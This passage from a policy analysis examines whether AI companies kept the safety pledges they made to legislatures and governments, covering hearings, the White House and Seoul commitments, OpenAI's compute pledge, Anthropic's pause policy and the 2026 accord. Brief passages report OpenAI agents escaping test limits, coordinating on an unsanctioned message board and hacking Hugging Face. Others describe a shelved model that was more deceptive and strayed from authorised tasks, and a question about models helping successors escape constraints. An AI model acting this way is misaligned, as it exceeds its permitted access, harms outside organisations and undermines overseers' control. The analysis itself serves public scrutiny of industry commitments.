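Altman gave one opinion in 2023 and a different one in 2025, and he told the senators part of the reason for the change. None of this is a broken pledge, because his first answer did not offer lasting support for a licensing law, even if some lawmakers took it that way.

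### OpenAI's promises to protect teenagers

On 16 September 2025, another Senate Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing on the harm chatbots can do to children. Matthew Raine testified that ChatGPT had "groomed" his 16-year-old son, Adam, to take his own life (Insurance Journal, *Parents Slam OpenAI, Character.AI Over Safety in Senate Hearing*, 2025). Raine and his wife, Maria, had sued OpenAI and Altman a few weeks earlier. He said OpenAI had put speed and market share ahead of young people's safety.

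OpenAI did not testify, but it made public promises around the time of the hearing. On 2 September it announced that it would introduce parental controls within a month. On the day of the hearing, Altman wrote that the company was building software to estimate users' ages from how they used ChatGPT, and that it would treat users as under 18 when unsure of their age. The timing suggests that senators were part of the intended audience.

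| Promise | Announced | Delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Parental controls within a month | 2 September 2025 | 29 September 2025 |
| Alerts to parents when a teenager seems to be in acute distress | 2 September 2025 | 29 September 2025, with the parental controls |
| Age prediction, with no date | 16 September 2025 | From 20 January 2026, with the EU to follow |

OpenAI met its only firm deadline. Parents who linked their account to a teenager's could set quiet hours, turn off features such as voice and image generation, and limit sensitive content. The teenager had to agree to the link and could later remove it, though OpenAI would tell the parent.

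Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, got around OpenAI's parental controls in about five minutes in October 2025 by logging out and opening a new account on the same computer. When he tested the distress alerts, which are meant to help a child in immediate danger, one took about a day to reach the parent. These were one reporter's tests soon after the launch, and OpenAI may have sped up the alerts since.

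Age prediction could close the gap that Fowler used, because it uses people's behaviour as well as the age they typed in. To judge it, outsiders would need to know what share of teenagers it classifies as adults and what share of adults it classifies as teenagers. OpenAI can lower the first share by treating users as teenagers when in doubt, as it promised, but this raises the second. Even a small error rate could leave many teenagers unprotected. If ten million teenagers used ChatGPT and the software missed 5 per cent of them, 500,000 would get the adult version.

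In November 2025 Common Sense Media, a US group that rates media for families, and a Stanford University laboratory tested the conversations themselves and judged ChatGPT and three rival chatbots unsafe for teenagers seeking mental health support. The chatbots often responded properly to a direct mention of self-harm but missed warning signs spread over a longer conversation. A parental alert has the same weakness if it depends on software recognising those signs.

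### Undertakings to Canada after Tumbler Ridge

In February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over conversations about violence but had not told the police. After the ban, Van Rootselaar opened a second account.

Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's representatives to Ottawa after the press reported the ban. In a letter to Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, OpenAI made three main commitments. It would refer more cases to the police, even when a user had not discussed a target, a method and a time. It would also set up a direct contact with Canadian police and improve its detection of banned users who came back. OpenAI added that under its new rules it would have reported the account it banned in 2025. Altman also agreed to apologise to the town and did so in a letter that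 April.

Because OpenAI made these pledges to ministers, no member of Parliament questioned the company about the wording. Outsiders also cannot easily check whether OpenAI has kept them. The police could confirm that they have a named contact, but checking the new reporting threshold would require a sample of the accounts that OpenAI banned for violent content and decided not to report, which only OpenAI has.

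British Columbia's government accuses OpenAI of withholding information both before and after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The province sued the company in a federal court in San Francisco in September 2026, alleging that OpenAI's leaders had rejected its reviewers' recommendation to tell the Royal Canadian Mounted Police about the shooter's account. The attorney general, Niki Sharma, also said that OpenAI had refused the province's request for the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). No court has ruled on the allegations. OpenAI responded that it "remains committed to working collaboratively with government and law enforcement officials".

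The refusal seems inconsistent with that statement, but it does not break the February undertakings, which concerned future threats. OpenAI had said earlier that it contacted the RCMP with information about the shooter after the attack, so it may have given police the records it refused to give the province. By September the province was also suing OpenAI, after announcing in July that it planned to, and companies rarely give evidence to an opponent before a court orders them to.

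Eight days after Sharma spoke, Prime Minister Mark Carney said Parliament would address AI safety that autumn. By then, media reports had suggested that ChatGPT coached the shooter. Karadeglija (2026) noted in *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* that it was unclear whether Carney meant the government's existing digital safety bill or a new one.

### The House Democrats' 23 questions

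In July 2026, several OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped the limits of a test. They communicated through an unsanctioned message board and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the British Parliament's science committee, described the incident in a letter to the UK's AI minister and asked whether the government still considered AI companies' voluntary commitments sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

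Representative Greg Casar and other US House Democrats sent three letters on 10 August. In one, they asked the Speaker, Mike Johnson, for public hearings at which the heads of the largest AI companies would testify under oath about what caused the recent incidents and whether the companies had been negligent. The other two went to the companies, and 29 members signed the one to OpenAI.

The company letters contained 23 numbered questions, with answers due on 24 August. Stanciuc attributes all 23 to the OpenAI letter in one place and to the two company letters together in another. One question was whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape its constraints. This is an unusually good question for a legislature to ask because it is a factual one that OpenAI's own records could settle.

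It is unclear whether OpenAI answered. The company would have risked little by missing the deadline, since members of the minority party cannot call a hearing or issue a subpoena. Johnson, who could have helped them get a hearing, had met Altman in June and called the conversation productive. Even majority-party senators had trouble getting full answers from Meta to their letters about children's safety.

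### New York City, 5 October 2026

On 5 October, before the House questioned the companies, the New York City Council questioned staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, as well as former employees who had criticised the industry. The companies sent specialists and policy staff rather than chief executives. Chen (2026), in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*, lists Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development and operations, and Logan Graham, who runs the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities. Alice Friend was due to represent Google and Shane Cahill to represent Meta. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, responded to a subpoena but was not expected to send anyone.

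The Council's speaker, Julie Menin, asked each company to quantify the risk of a catastrophe. Dwyer did not know the figure and argued that it made no difference, because a chance of 1, 10 or 20 per cent was not "remotely acceptable". Dwyer said developers should not train a model unless they can make an "extremely strong case" that people can keep it under control. Izaguirre (2026) reports in *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* that Menin called the answer "flippant at best".

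Dwyer's answer was more substantial than that, because it set a standard that OpenAI would fail if it trained a model without such a case. But Dwyer did not know the size of the risk, so the Council could not tell whether OpenAI's current work met the standard. Dwyer could reply that Menin had asked about AI as a whole, and that a developer can make a strong case about its own model without knowing what its rivals will do. Even so, someone outside the company has to decide whether a case is strong enough, because OpenAI has a commercial interest in accepting its own argument.

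BKReader's *AI Could 'End in Human Extinction'* reports that Cahill told Menin he did not have a precise framework in front of him for quantifying the risk. Graham welcomed "smart regulation" and agreed that state and local governments should help develop it. The Council was considering bills that would require outside approval of AI systems used in the city, let individuals sue developers and give whistleblowers a share of fines. Izaguirre reported that the company witnesses were open to some of the Council's suggestions, but he did not specify which. Unless a witness named a bill, the Council will find it hard to object if a company later lobbies against one.

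New York City's Public Advocate, Jumaane Williams, asked the witnesses which guardrail they would fight hardest and why, according to a press release from his office (NYC Public Advocate, 2026). A direct answer would have been useful, because a company that names the rule it opposes makes it harder for itself to oppose the others.

The table lists the companies' reported positions on three subjects. It includes the Illinois bills because they show what two of the companies were willing to support in writing.

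| Company | Testing before release | Reporting incidents | Liability for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Vague: no training without an "extremely strong case" for human control | No reported commitment | No guarantee to accept it; backed one Illinois bill |
| Anthropic | Vague: welcomed "smart regulation" | None reported at the hearing; supported a reporting system in Illinois | No guarantee to accept it; opposed the bill OpenAI backed |
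| Google | No reported commitment | No reported commitment | No guarantee to accept it |
| Meta | No reported commitment | No reported commitment | No guarantee to accept it |

The entries on guarantees are the weakest because they come from an article tagged as AI-assisted that treats the four companies as a group. The article, KPRC AM 950's *AI Leaders Struggle To Address Safety Risks* (2026), reports that the companies could not guarantee that their systems would always follow safeguards or that the companies would accept legal responsibility for harm. They were right not to guarantee that their systems would always follow safeguards, because no developer could honestly do so.

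Press reports also cover only a small part of what the witnesses said. The hearing lasted more than ten hours and had 106 speakers, according to BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts*, which offers a full transcript to download. That transcript may contain firmer commitments that the press did not report.

Dwyer's standard is the closest thing to a pledge in the reported answers, but two months is too short to tell whether OpenAI will turn down or delay a training run because the case for control is weak. The companies had also just agreed with the White House to take voluntary steps, so it may be hard to tell which promise caused any change in their conduct.

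### Westminster, 13 October 2026

The UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee questioned the same four companies eight days later. It had published its likely questions three weeks in advance in *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026). They included whether the law should require safety testing before release or let companies decide which models need it, and whether the companies would accept mandatory reporting of serious incidents, including models that deceive people or get round safeguards. Witnesses therefore had little reason to say they needed more time to find out their company's position.

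The companies again sent policy executives. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists Lord Booth-Smith for Anthropic, Tom Duff Gordon for OpenAI, Owen Larter for Google DeepMind and Rob Sherman for Meta. They appeared after a panel that included two former OpenAI researchers, and the committee asked them about that panel's evidence.

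One of the two, Daniel Kokotajlo, testified that he had felt pressure at OpenAI "to mince my words a bit in my public communications" and that the company had stopped some internal research and forecasts from being published. The other, Steven Adler, described resistance inside the company to calling its technology dangerous. Adler, who left in late 2024, accepted that the culture may have changed (Koopman, 2026, *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs*). If their accounts are right, MPs cannot assume that a company's public research reflects everything its staff believe about the risks, and they have more reason to ask for internal documents.

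The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, afterwards complained of "disarray among the tech giants over the rules needed to keep us safe" in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). His statement suggests that the four companies disagreed in front of MPs, as OpenAI and Anthropic had done in Illinois, but it does not identify who took which side. Disagreement can help legislators, because when one developer accepts a rule that another calls unworkable, MPs can ask the second how it differs from the first.

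Byrne's committee has said that it will track commitments and return to unanswered questions. That should make it harder for a company to quietly drop a promise, provided the committee records exactly what each witness agreed to. Its November report, *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026), called for legal powers over testing and incident reporting without waiting to see whether the companies would keep their word.

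## How well have AI companies kept voluntary safety commitments made elsewhere?

Few of the AI developers' statements to legislatures are specific enough and old enough to judge. But since 2023 the same companies have made written safety commitments to governments and the public, and their record on those is mixed. The leading developers published most of the documents they promised, some late. They have given outsiders much less evidence about their internal conduct, such as how they guard their models against theft or how much computing power they devote to safety research.

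A company has similar incentives when it testifies and when it makes a written commitment. It wants credit for acting responsibly, and neither a Senate committee nor a White House official can fine it for breaking a voluntary promise. Written commitments are easier to study because everyone can read the same text. They may also make companies look more reliable than they are, since a company can settle the wording in advance and leave out whatever it doubts it can deliver.

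### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to:

- have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous abilities, a practice called red-teaming
- share information about risks with governments and other companies
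- protect their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which let anyone who copies them run it
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- help people recognise AI-generated sound and images
- report publicly what their models can and cannot do, and how they tested them
- study risks to society and protect children and privacy
- use AI to help with problems such as climate change and cancer.

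Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. They split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text, and looked for evidence in what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, leaving out leaks and press reports. A company got one point for an indicator if its documents showed that it had done what the text described, and zero otherwise.

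Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team settled their disagreements. The two agreed on 363, or 76 per cent, well below the 93 per cent agreement among the political scientists who judged whether parties had fulfilled their election pledges. Wang and colleagues blamed vague wording for many of the disagreements. It is hard to say, for example, what a company must do to keep a promise of "advancing privacy".

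The average score in the published version is 52 per cent. An earlier version put it at 53 per cent and gave these scores for each company:

| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

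The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models. Companies that signed in the first round also scored better on average than those that signed in the second. The second group had more than 15 months before the cut-off, so Wang and colleagues suspected that the first signatories' business practices had been closer to the commitments from the start. Apple, which signed later, had only about five months before the cut-off.

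The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 per cent. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia, and none got full marks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators. (The earlier version also gives an average of 22.9 per cent for this commitment, but that must be an error. With 11 companies at zero and the other five missing at least one indicator, the average could not exceed 20.8 per cent.)

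Rewards for reporting flaws came next, at 34 per cent, which is more surprising because a company that offers a reward normally wants people to know about it. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government. They earned it through agreements that let a federal institute test their models, and executives' testimony to Congress did not count.

Some of the high scores are less impressive than they look. The average for labelling AI-generated sound and images was 92 per cent, but half the companies got the points automatically because they made no models that produced either. Without those automatic points, the overall average would be about 49 per cent. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which it would probably have done anyway to attract customers.

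### What a score of zero means

A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence. The company may have broken its promise, or it may have kept it and published nothing. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so a company could have met the other seven and still scored badly.

This matters most for the security of model weights. Companies have a good reason not to describe their defences in detail, because a thief could use the description. But for each of the three indicators, at least one company had published enough to meet it, so the others could probably have disclosed something without much danger. Anthropic, for instance, disclosed a programme for detecting insider threats, and OpenAI and Microsoft described controls on who could access their models.

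The scores can also be too generous, because the researchers relied on what companies said about themselves and gave credit for helpful steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the commitment. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child sexual exploitation. The 52 per cent average is best read as the share of the commitments for which companies had published reasonable evidence, and the share they kept could be higher or lower.

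The July 2023 commitments covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-4. In September the White House changed this to models more powerful than the signatory's own best model. Wang and colleagues scored each company on its main model at the end of 2024. This is a sensible way to compare companies, but a first-round signatory whose models never surpassed GPT-4 could argue that the commitments required very little of it.

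The study also cannot show how much the companies changed because of the commitments, since researchers would need to know what each company was doing before it signed. Wang and colleagues suggested that future signatories publish a report after six months on what they had done about each commitment. They also recommended more precise wording, and different commitments for companies that build models and those that mainly use them.

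### The safety frameworks promised in Seoul

A commitment with a deadline gives better evidence of whether it changed anything. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would each publish a safety framework by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. A safety framework is a policy on which risks a company tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. Four more companies joined the commitment later.

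METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted 12 companies with published frameworks in 2025.

| First published | Companies |
|---|---|
| Before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google |
| Later in 2024 | Magic, Naver |
| February 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia |
| Draft in February 2025, final version in August | xAI |

The Seoul commitments cannot have caused the first three frameworks, which already existed. The cluster of frameworks in February 2025 is much stronger evidence that the commitments had an effect. Companies that had gone nine months without a framework produced one within days of that month's summit, and the timing is hard to explain without the deadline.

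Among the big American developers, Elon Musk's company xAI was the clearest case of lateness. Its February draft applied only to models it was not yet developing, and it left out how the company would choose and apply safeguards, which was a central part of the promise. xAI had three months under the draft to produce a revised version, but it missed that deadline in May and published its framework in August, six months after the summit. The eight signatories missing from METR's count, including Mistral of France and Zhipu of China, did worse.

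Besides publishing frameworks, the companies had agreed to be open about how they applied them, but the Seoul text gave no timetable for this. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 but did not publish safety information about it until weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, which Google maintained it was honouring. Their complaint was fair, since information about a model's risks is most useful before millions of people start using it, but Google had not promised to publish by the day of release.

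The most demanding commitment in the Seoul text was a promise by companies not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. Each company sets its own thresholds and judges its own safeguards, so an outsider would struggle to show that a company had broken this promise.

### The accord on AI and elections

In February 2024, 20 technology companies signed an accord in Munich on deceptive AI content in that year's elections, and the number later rose to 27. The signatories included OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and X. They made eight commitments that ran to the end of 2024, several of them in cautious language. For example, the platforms promised to "seek" to detect deceptive election content, a commitment that a company could keep while missing nearly all such content.

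The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, reviewed the accord's results in February 2025. Companies had reported work such as labelling AI-generated images and directing users to official voting information. But the accord had no reporting requirement and no independent check on their claims, so the center had to rely largely on the companies' own accounts. Wang and colleagues had the same problem with the White House commitments.

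The elections don't show whether the accord worked. Meta reported in December 2024 that AI-generated content had made up less than 1 per cent of the election, political and social misinformation that its fact-checkers rated. That is encouraging, but fact-checkers see only a small part of what people post. Deceptive AI content might also have been rare because campaigns and propagandists found cheaper methods good enough. The companies did not publish how much of this material their new measures had stopped, which a researcher would need to know to credit the accord.

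### OpenAI's 20 per cent of computing power

OpenAI made one of the few voluntary AI commitments with a number in it. In July 2023 it announced a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised to devote 20 per cent of "the compute we've secured to date" to this problem over the next four years. Compute means computing power. Researchers need it for experiments on large models, and every other team at the company wants it too.

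Fortune reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had not come close to keeping its commitment. Its sources said the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned that month and wrote that his colleagues had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after announcing it.

OpenAI may have broken this promise, but the wording leaves it several defences. The four years don't end until July 2027, and the company never said it would spend a fifth in each of them. When five US senators asked in July 2024 whether OpenAI would honour the pledge, the company replied that it had always meant safety work across the whole company, not just one team. The original announcement partly supports this, because OpenAI wrote there that it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI also described the purpose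 as solving the alignment of superintelligence, which is much narrower than safety work in general, a category that could include spam filters.

The words "secured to date" matter even more because they tie the promise to the computing power that OpenAI had in mid-2023. A growing company can meet a fixed target with a shrinking share of its computing power. If a company starts with 100 units, triples its supply every year and sets aside 20 units for safety research, the share for safety falls from 20% to about 7% after one year and about 2% after two.

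| Year | Total supply | Set aside for safety | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| 2 | 300 | 20 | 6.7% |
| 3 | 900 | 20 | 2.2% |
| 4 | 2,700 | 20 | 0.7% |

The figures are invented, but the problem applies to any fast-growing company. Altman made the pledge even less clear in August 2024, when he wrote that OpenAI was committed to giving safety "at least 20% of the computing resources". Without the words "secured to date", that sounds like a fifth of all OpenAI's computing power, a far larger promise. OpenAI has not published figures that would let anyone test either version. Yet this should be among the simplest commitments to verify, since a company that rations computing power among its teams must keep some record of who gets it.

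### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic made a more ambitious promise in September 2023, when it published the first safety framework by a major developer. The framework set out levels of dangerous ability, with stricter safeguards at each higher level, and committed the company to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Anthropic did not make this commitment conditional on rivals doing the same.

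In February 2026 Anthropic removed that unilateral commitment. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping would not have helped anyone. Anthropic had also found it harder than expected to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, and it doubted that one company could provide the strongest safeguards without government help.

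The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models and a plan for improving its safeguards. It says it may still delay development, mainly if it is ahead of its rivals and thinks the risk of a catastrophe is significant.

Anthropic's argument about rivals is serious. If three companies are equally advanced and one pauses, the public still faces the risk from the other two, and the company that paused loses much of its influence over them. But Anthropic could have foreseen this in 2023, when it made the promise and earned a good deal of trust for it. A promise to pause also matters most when competitors are close behind, because a company then has the most to lose by pausing. Under the new policy, Anthropic is least likely to pause in that situation.

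In November 2026 more than 1,000 people signed a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organised the statement and cited the February change, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

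Anthropic appears to have withdrawn its pledge rather than violated it. The 2023 policy allowed amendments with board approval, Anthropic announced the change openly, and there is no public evidence that it had continued past a point where the old rule required a pause. The distinction makes little difference to anyone who had relied on the pledge. The change is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitment not to develop a model whose risks a company cannot contain, which made no exception for companies with reckless rivals.

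One advantage of the new reports over the old promise is that anyone can see whether Anthropic publishes them on time and whether they are any good. Nobody could check whether Anthropic would pause until the time came to do so.

### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

Companies sometimes hold back a product even when doing so is against their own interests. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads its safety work, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

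This is better evidence of restraint than a published policy, because OpenAI gave up a product it had already built. Altman presented it as part of a wider approach. The next day, he said that OpenAI was "pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). In November, the company added in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

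It is hard to know how much the decision cost OpenAI. The company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so it may have lost only a month or two of sales, and it could have reused much of the work. Outside pressure had also been building since OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July. Releasing a model with similar known problems would also have been a considerable commercial risk.

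OpenAI seems to have been less careful earlier in the year. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) recounts a New York Times report, published the day after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed safety concerns from their own staff months before the company's models started breaking into other organisations' computers. This report and the Astra news could both be accurate. The company may have tightened its standards after the hacking, or it may apply them more firmly to some warnings than to others. Outsiders cannot tell which from one decision, particularly as OpenAI chose the tests and the pass mark.

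OpenAI also made the decision after it had trained GPT-6.1 Astra. This shows that the company will sometimes decline to release a finished model, but the standard that Morgan Dwyer gave the New York City Council a week later would have to stop a model before training began.

### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, the day after the GPT-6.1 Astra news, President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a new set of voluntary commitments. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Trump published the document as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using his preferred term for AI, "super intelligence", but Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* gives its title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier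 Responsibilities".

All of the six companies except xAI had also signed the 2023 commitments. Microsoft and Amazon signed in 2023 but not in 2026, although Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting. Microsoft's absence is more striking because, as New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026) notes, the company is developing its own models and holds stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

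The accord runs to less than 400 words and consists mainly of four layers of checks:

1. The company monitors its models during training and use for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and ensures that they do not hack other systems "in unintended ways".
2. An internal team makes sure that these controls are working as intended.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses the controls too.
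4. A committee of the company's board of directors considers the findings of the internal and external reviewers.

On paper, the accord is a better arrangement than the White House commitments of 2023. Those commitments included outside red-teaming, but under the accord an auditor examines a company's controls as well as its models, and can report to a board committee. It is also easy to check whether a company has an outside auditor and a board committee. However, Rugaber and colleagues noted that the companies were already doing some of these things or had promised them before. As with the 2023 commitments, it will be hard to tell what the accord has changed.

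The main weakness is how much the companies decide for themselves. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, argues in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the accord leaves them free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Each company decides what counts as a robust control, so an auditor can confirm that a company complies fully with rules that are weak. EY's assessment of Meta's moderation statistics had a similar limit, since it tested them only against Meta's own definitions.

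The accord has no penalty for breaking it and no regulator to enforce it, so nobody can use it to fine a company or stop a release. Trump called it "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it, along with a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise". On 4 October he announced a task force on AI under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, which could embarrass a company that ignored the accord. Amodei called the accord "a start", while Musk said the executives had essentially agreed to be "grading each other's homework".

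Eric Barbry, a French lawyer quoted in New Vision, asked who would punish companies that failed to comply, and pointed out that an audit would not prevent incidents like the recent hacking. He also thought that companies could not simply ignore such codes while calls for regulation were growing. That is probably the best argument for the accord, because the signatories know that Congress may act if they fail. The accord acknowledges that over time it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or ...".

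The threat of legislation was not very strong on the day the companies signed. Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a bill that would have created an AI Safety Board with enforceable standards. It would have required developers to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if they posed an imminent threat to national security. Senator Ted Cruz blocked the bill, arguing that it gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson left the White House meeting without committing to any legislation and instead praised the companies' statement of principles.

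The accord also does not require companies to publish anything. The auditor's findings go to the board committee, which can keep them private, so the public might never learn that a company had failed an audit or ignored its auditor's advice. More than a year earlier, Wang and colleagues had recommended that such commitments be publicly verifiable. Under the method they used to score the 2023 commitments, a company could do everything it promised in the accord and still get zero.

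## What does the record imply for relying on voluntary AI safety commitments?

How far lawmakers can rely on an AI company's voluntary commitment depends on what it promised. They can reasonably expect the large developers to publish a promised document or launch a promised feature roughly on time. They have much less reason to expect a company to do something expensive that outsiders can't see, such as halting work on a dangerous model. This conclusion rests on a small set of cases and on research on other industries, which is mostly consistent with those cases but raises some doubt about whether outside checks would solve the problem.

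### The cases side by side

In this table, "cost" is a rough judgement of what full delivery would take in money, staff or lost business. "Visible" means an outsider could tell whether the company had delivered.

| Case | Type of statement | Deadline | Cost | Visible | Outside monitor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equifax: free credit lock (2017) | Pledge | January 2018 | Low | Yes | None | On time, still free |
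| Facebook: 20,000 safety staff (2018) | Pledge | End of 2018 | High | Partly | None | Apparently met |
| Facebook: better hate speech tools (2018) | Forecast | 2023–2028 | No commitment | Little | None | Right about the technology |
| Facebook: audits of old apps (2018) | Pledge | None | High | Little | Massachusetts, later | Investigated; number of audits unknown |
| Amazon: sellers' data (2019) | Statement of practice | None | Medium | Little | None | False in its broad form |
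| Amazon: sellers' data in Europe (2022) | Binding commitment | Runs to about 2027 | Medium | Little | Independent trustee | No public measure |
| Instagram: parental controls (2021) | Pledge | March 2022 | Low | Yes | None | On time; gaps in 2025 |
| Instagram: Take a Break prompts (2021) | Pledge | None | Low | Yes | None | Launched; apparently gone by 2025 |
| TikTok: data firewall (2023) | Pledge | None | High | Little | Oracle, a contractor | Unfinished a year later |
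| Microsoft: security repairs (2024) | Pledge | None | High | Little | Federal briefing only | Known from Microsoft's own reports |
| OpenAI: computing power for safety (2023) | Voluntary commitment | July 2027 | High | Little | None | Reportedly far behind in 2024 |
| Anthropic: pausing if unsafe (2023) | Voluntary commitment | None | High | Little | None | Withdrawn in 2026 |
| Seoul: safety frameworks (2024) | Voluntary commitment | February 2025 | Low | Yes | None | 12 of 20 companies published |
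| OpenAI: parental controls (2025) | Voluntary commitment | One month | Low | Yes | None | On time; easy to bypass |

All five of the promises that were easy to fulfill and publicly visible produced at least partial results. Equifax, Instagram and OpenAI met firm deadlines, and most of the Seoul signatories published a framework. Problems tended to come later, when features disappeared or turned out to have gaps.

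Five promises were both expensive and hard for outsiders to check: Facebook's app audits, TikTok's firewall, Microsoft's security work, OpenAI's computing power and Anthropic's pause. None has public proof of full delivery. Companies can keep expensive promises, as Facebook did with its hiring pledge, which set a number and a date.

These patterns are suggestive but fragile. Only TikTok's and Anthropic's promises clearly went unfulfilled, at least for a time. The other three may yet turn out well, and a promise will look doubtful in any such table if outsiders can't see whether the company kept it, even if it did. Every promise here that was easy to keep was also visible, so we can't separate the effect of difficulty from that of visibility. Knowing that a company struggled with a promise also makes it easy to rate that promise as hard to keep. With only one independent monitor among the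 cases, the table contains almost no evidence on whether monitoring works.

### The chemical industry's promise to police itself

Other industries have a longer record of voluntary commitments, and researchers have studied the American chemical industry especially closely. After a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the reputation of the whole industry suffered. The share of the US public with a favourable view of it fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990.

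The main trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme all its members had to adopt. Its six codes listed more than 100 management practices. One code, for example, required companies to keep reducing waste but let them decide by how much. Companies graded their own progress each year, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short. A member of its board called this a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". AI safety frameworks leave developers similar freedom.

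*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the programme made companies cleaner. The programme's supporters thought peer pressure, shared values and the exchange of good practice could change behaviour without penalties. Sceptics expected companies to join to improve their reputations and then do little.

King and Lenox used the toxic emissions reports that plants must file with the US Environmental Protection Agency. Their sample covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. Between 130 and 160 of the firms took part in Responsible Care. These were mostly large firms, so they owned about a third of the plants.

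Some chemicals are far more dangerous than others, so King and Lenox weighted each one by how small a spill the government required companies to report. A pound of a chemical with a one-pound limit counted as much as 5,000 pounds of a chemical with a 5,000-pound limit. They then estimated what a plant of a given size, in a given branch of the industry and a given year, would normally emit:

relative emissions = actual weighted emissions − expected weighted emissions

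A plant with a positive score was dirtier than its peers. King and Lenox averaged the scores of each firm's plants, giving larger plants more weight, and measured how the average changed from year to year.

Firms that polluted more than was typical for their branch of the industry were more likely to join the programme. In the main analysis, members then improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was not statistically significant when King and Lenox used a stricter method that compared each firm with itself over time. That method relies on firms that joined or left during the period, and there were few of those. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about claiming that the programme slowed members' improvement, but more confident that it had not sped it up.

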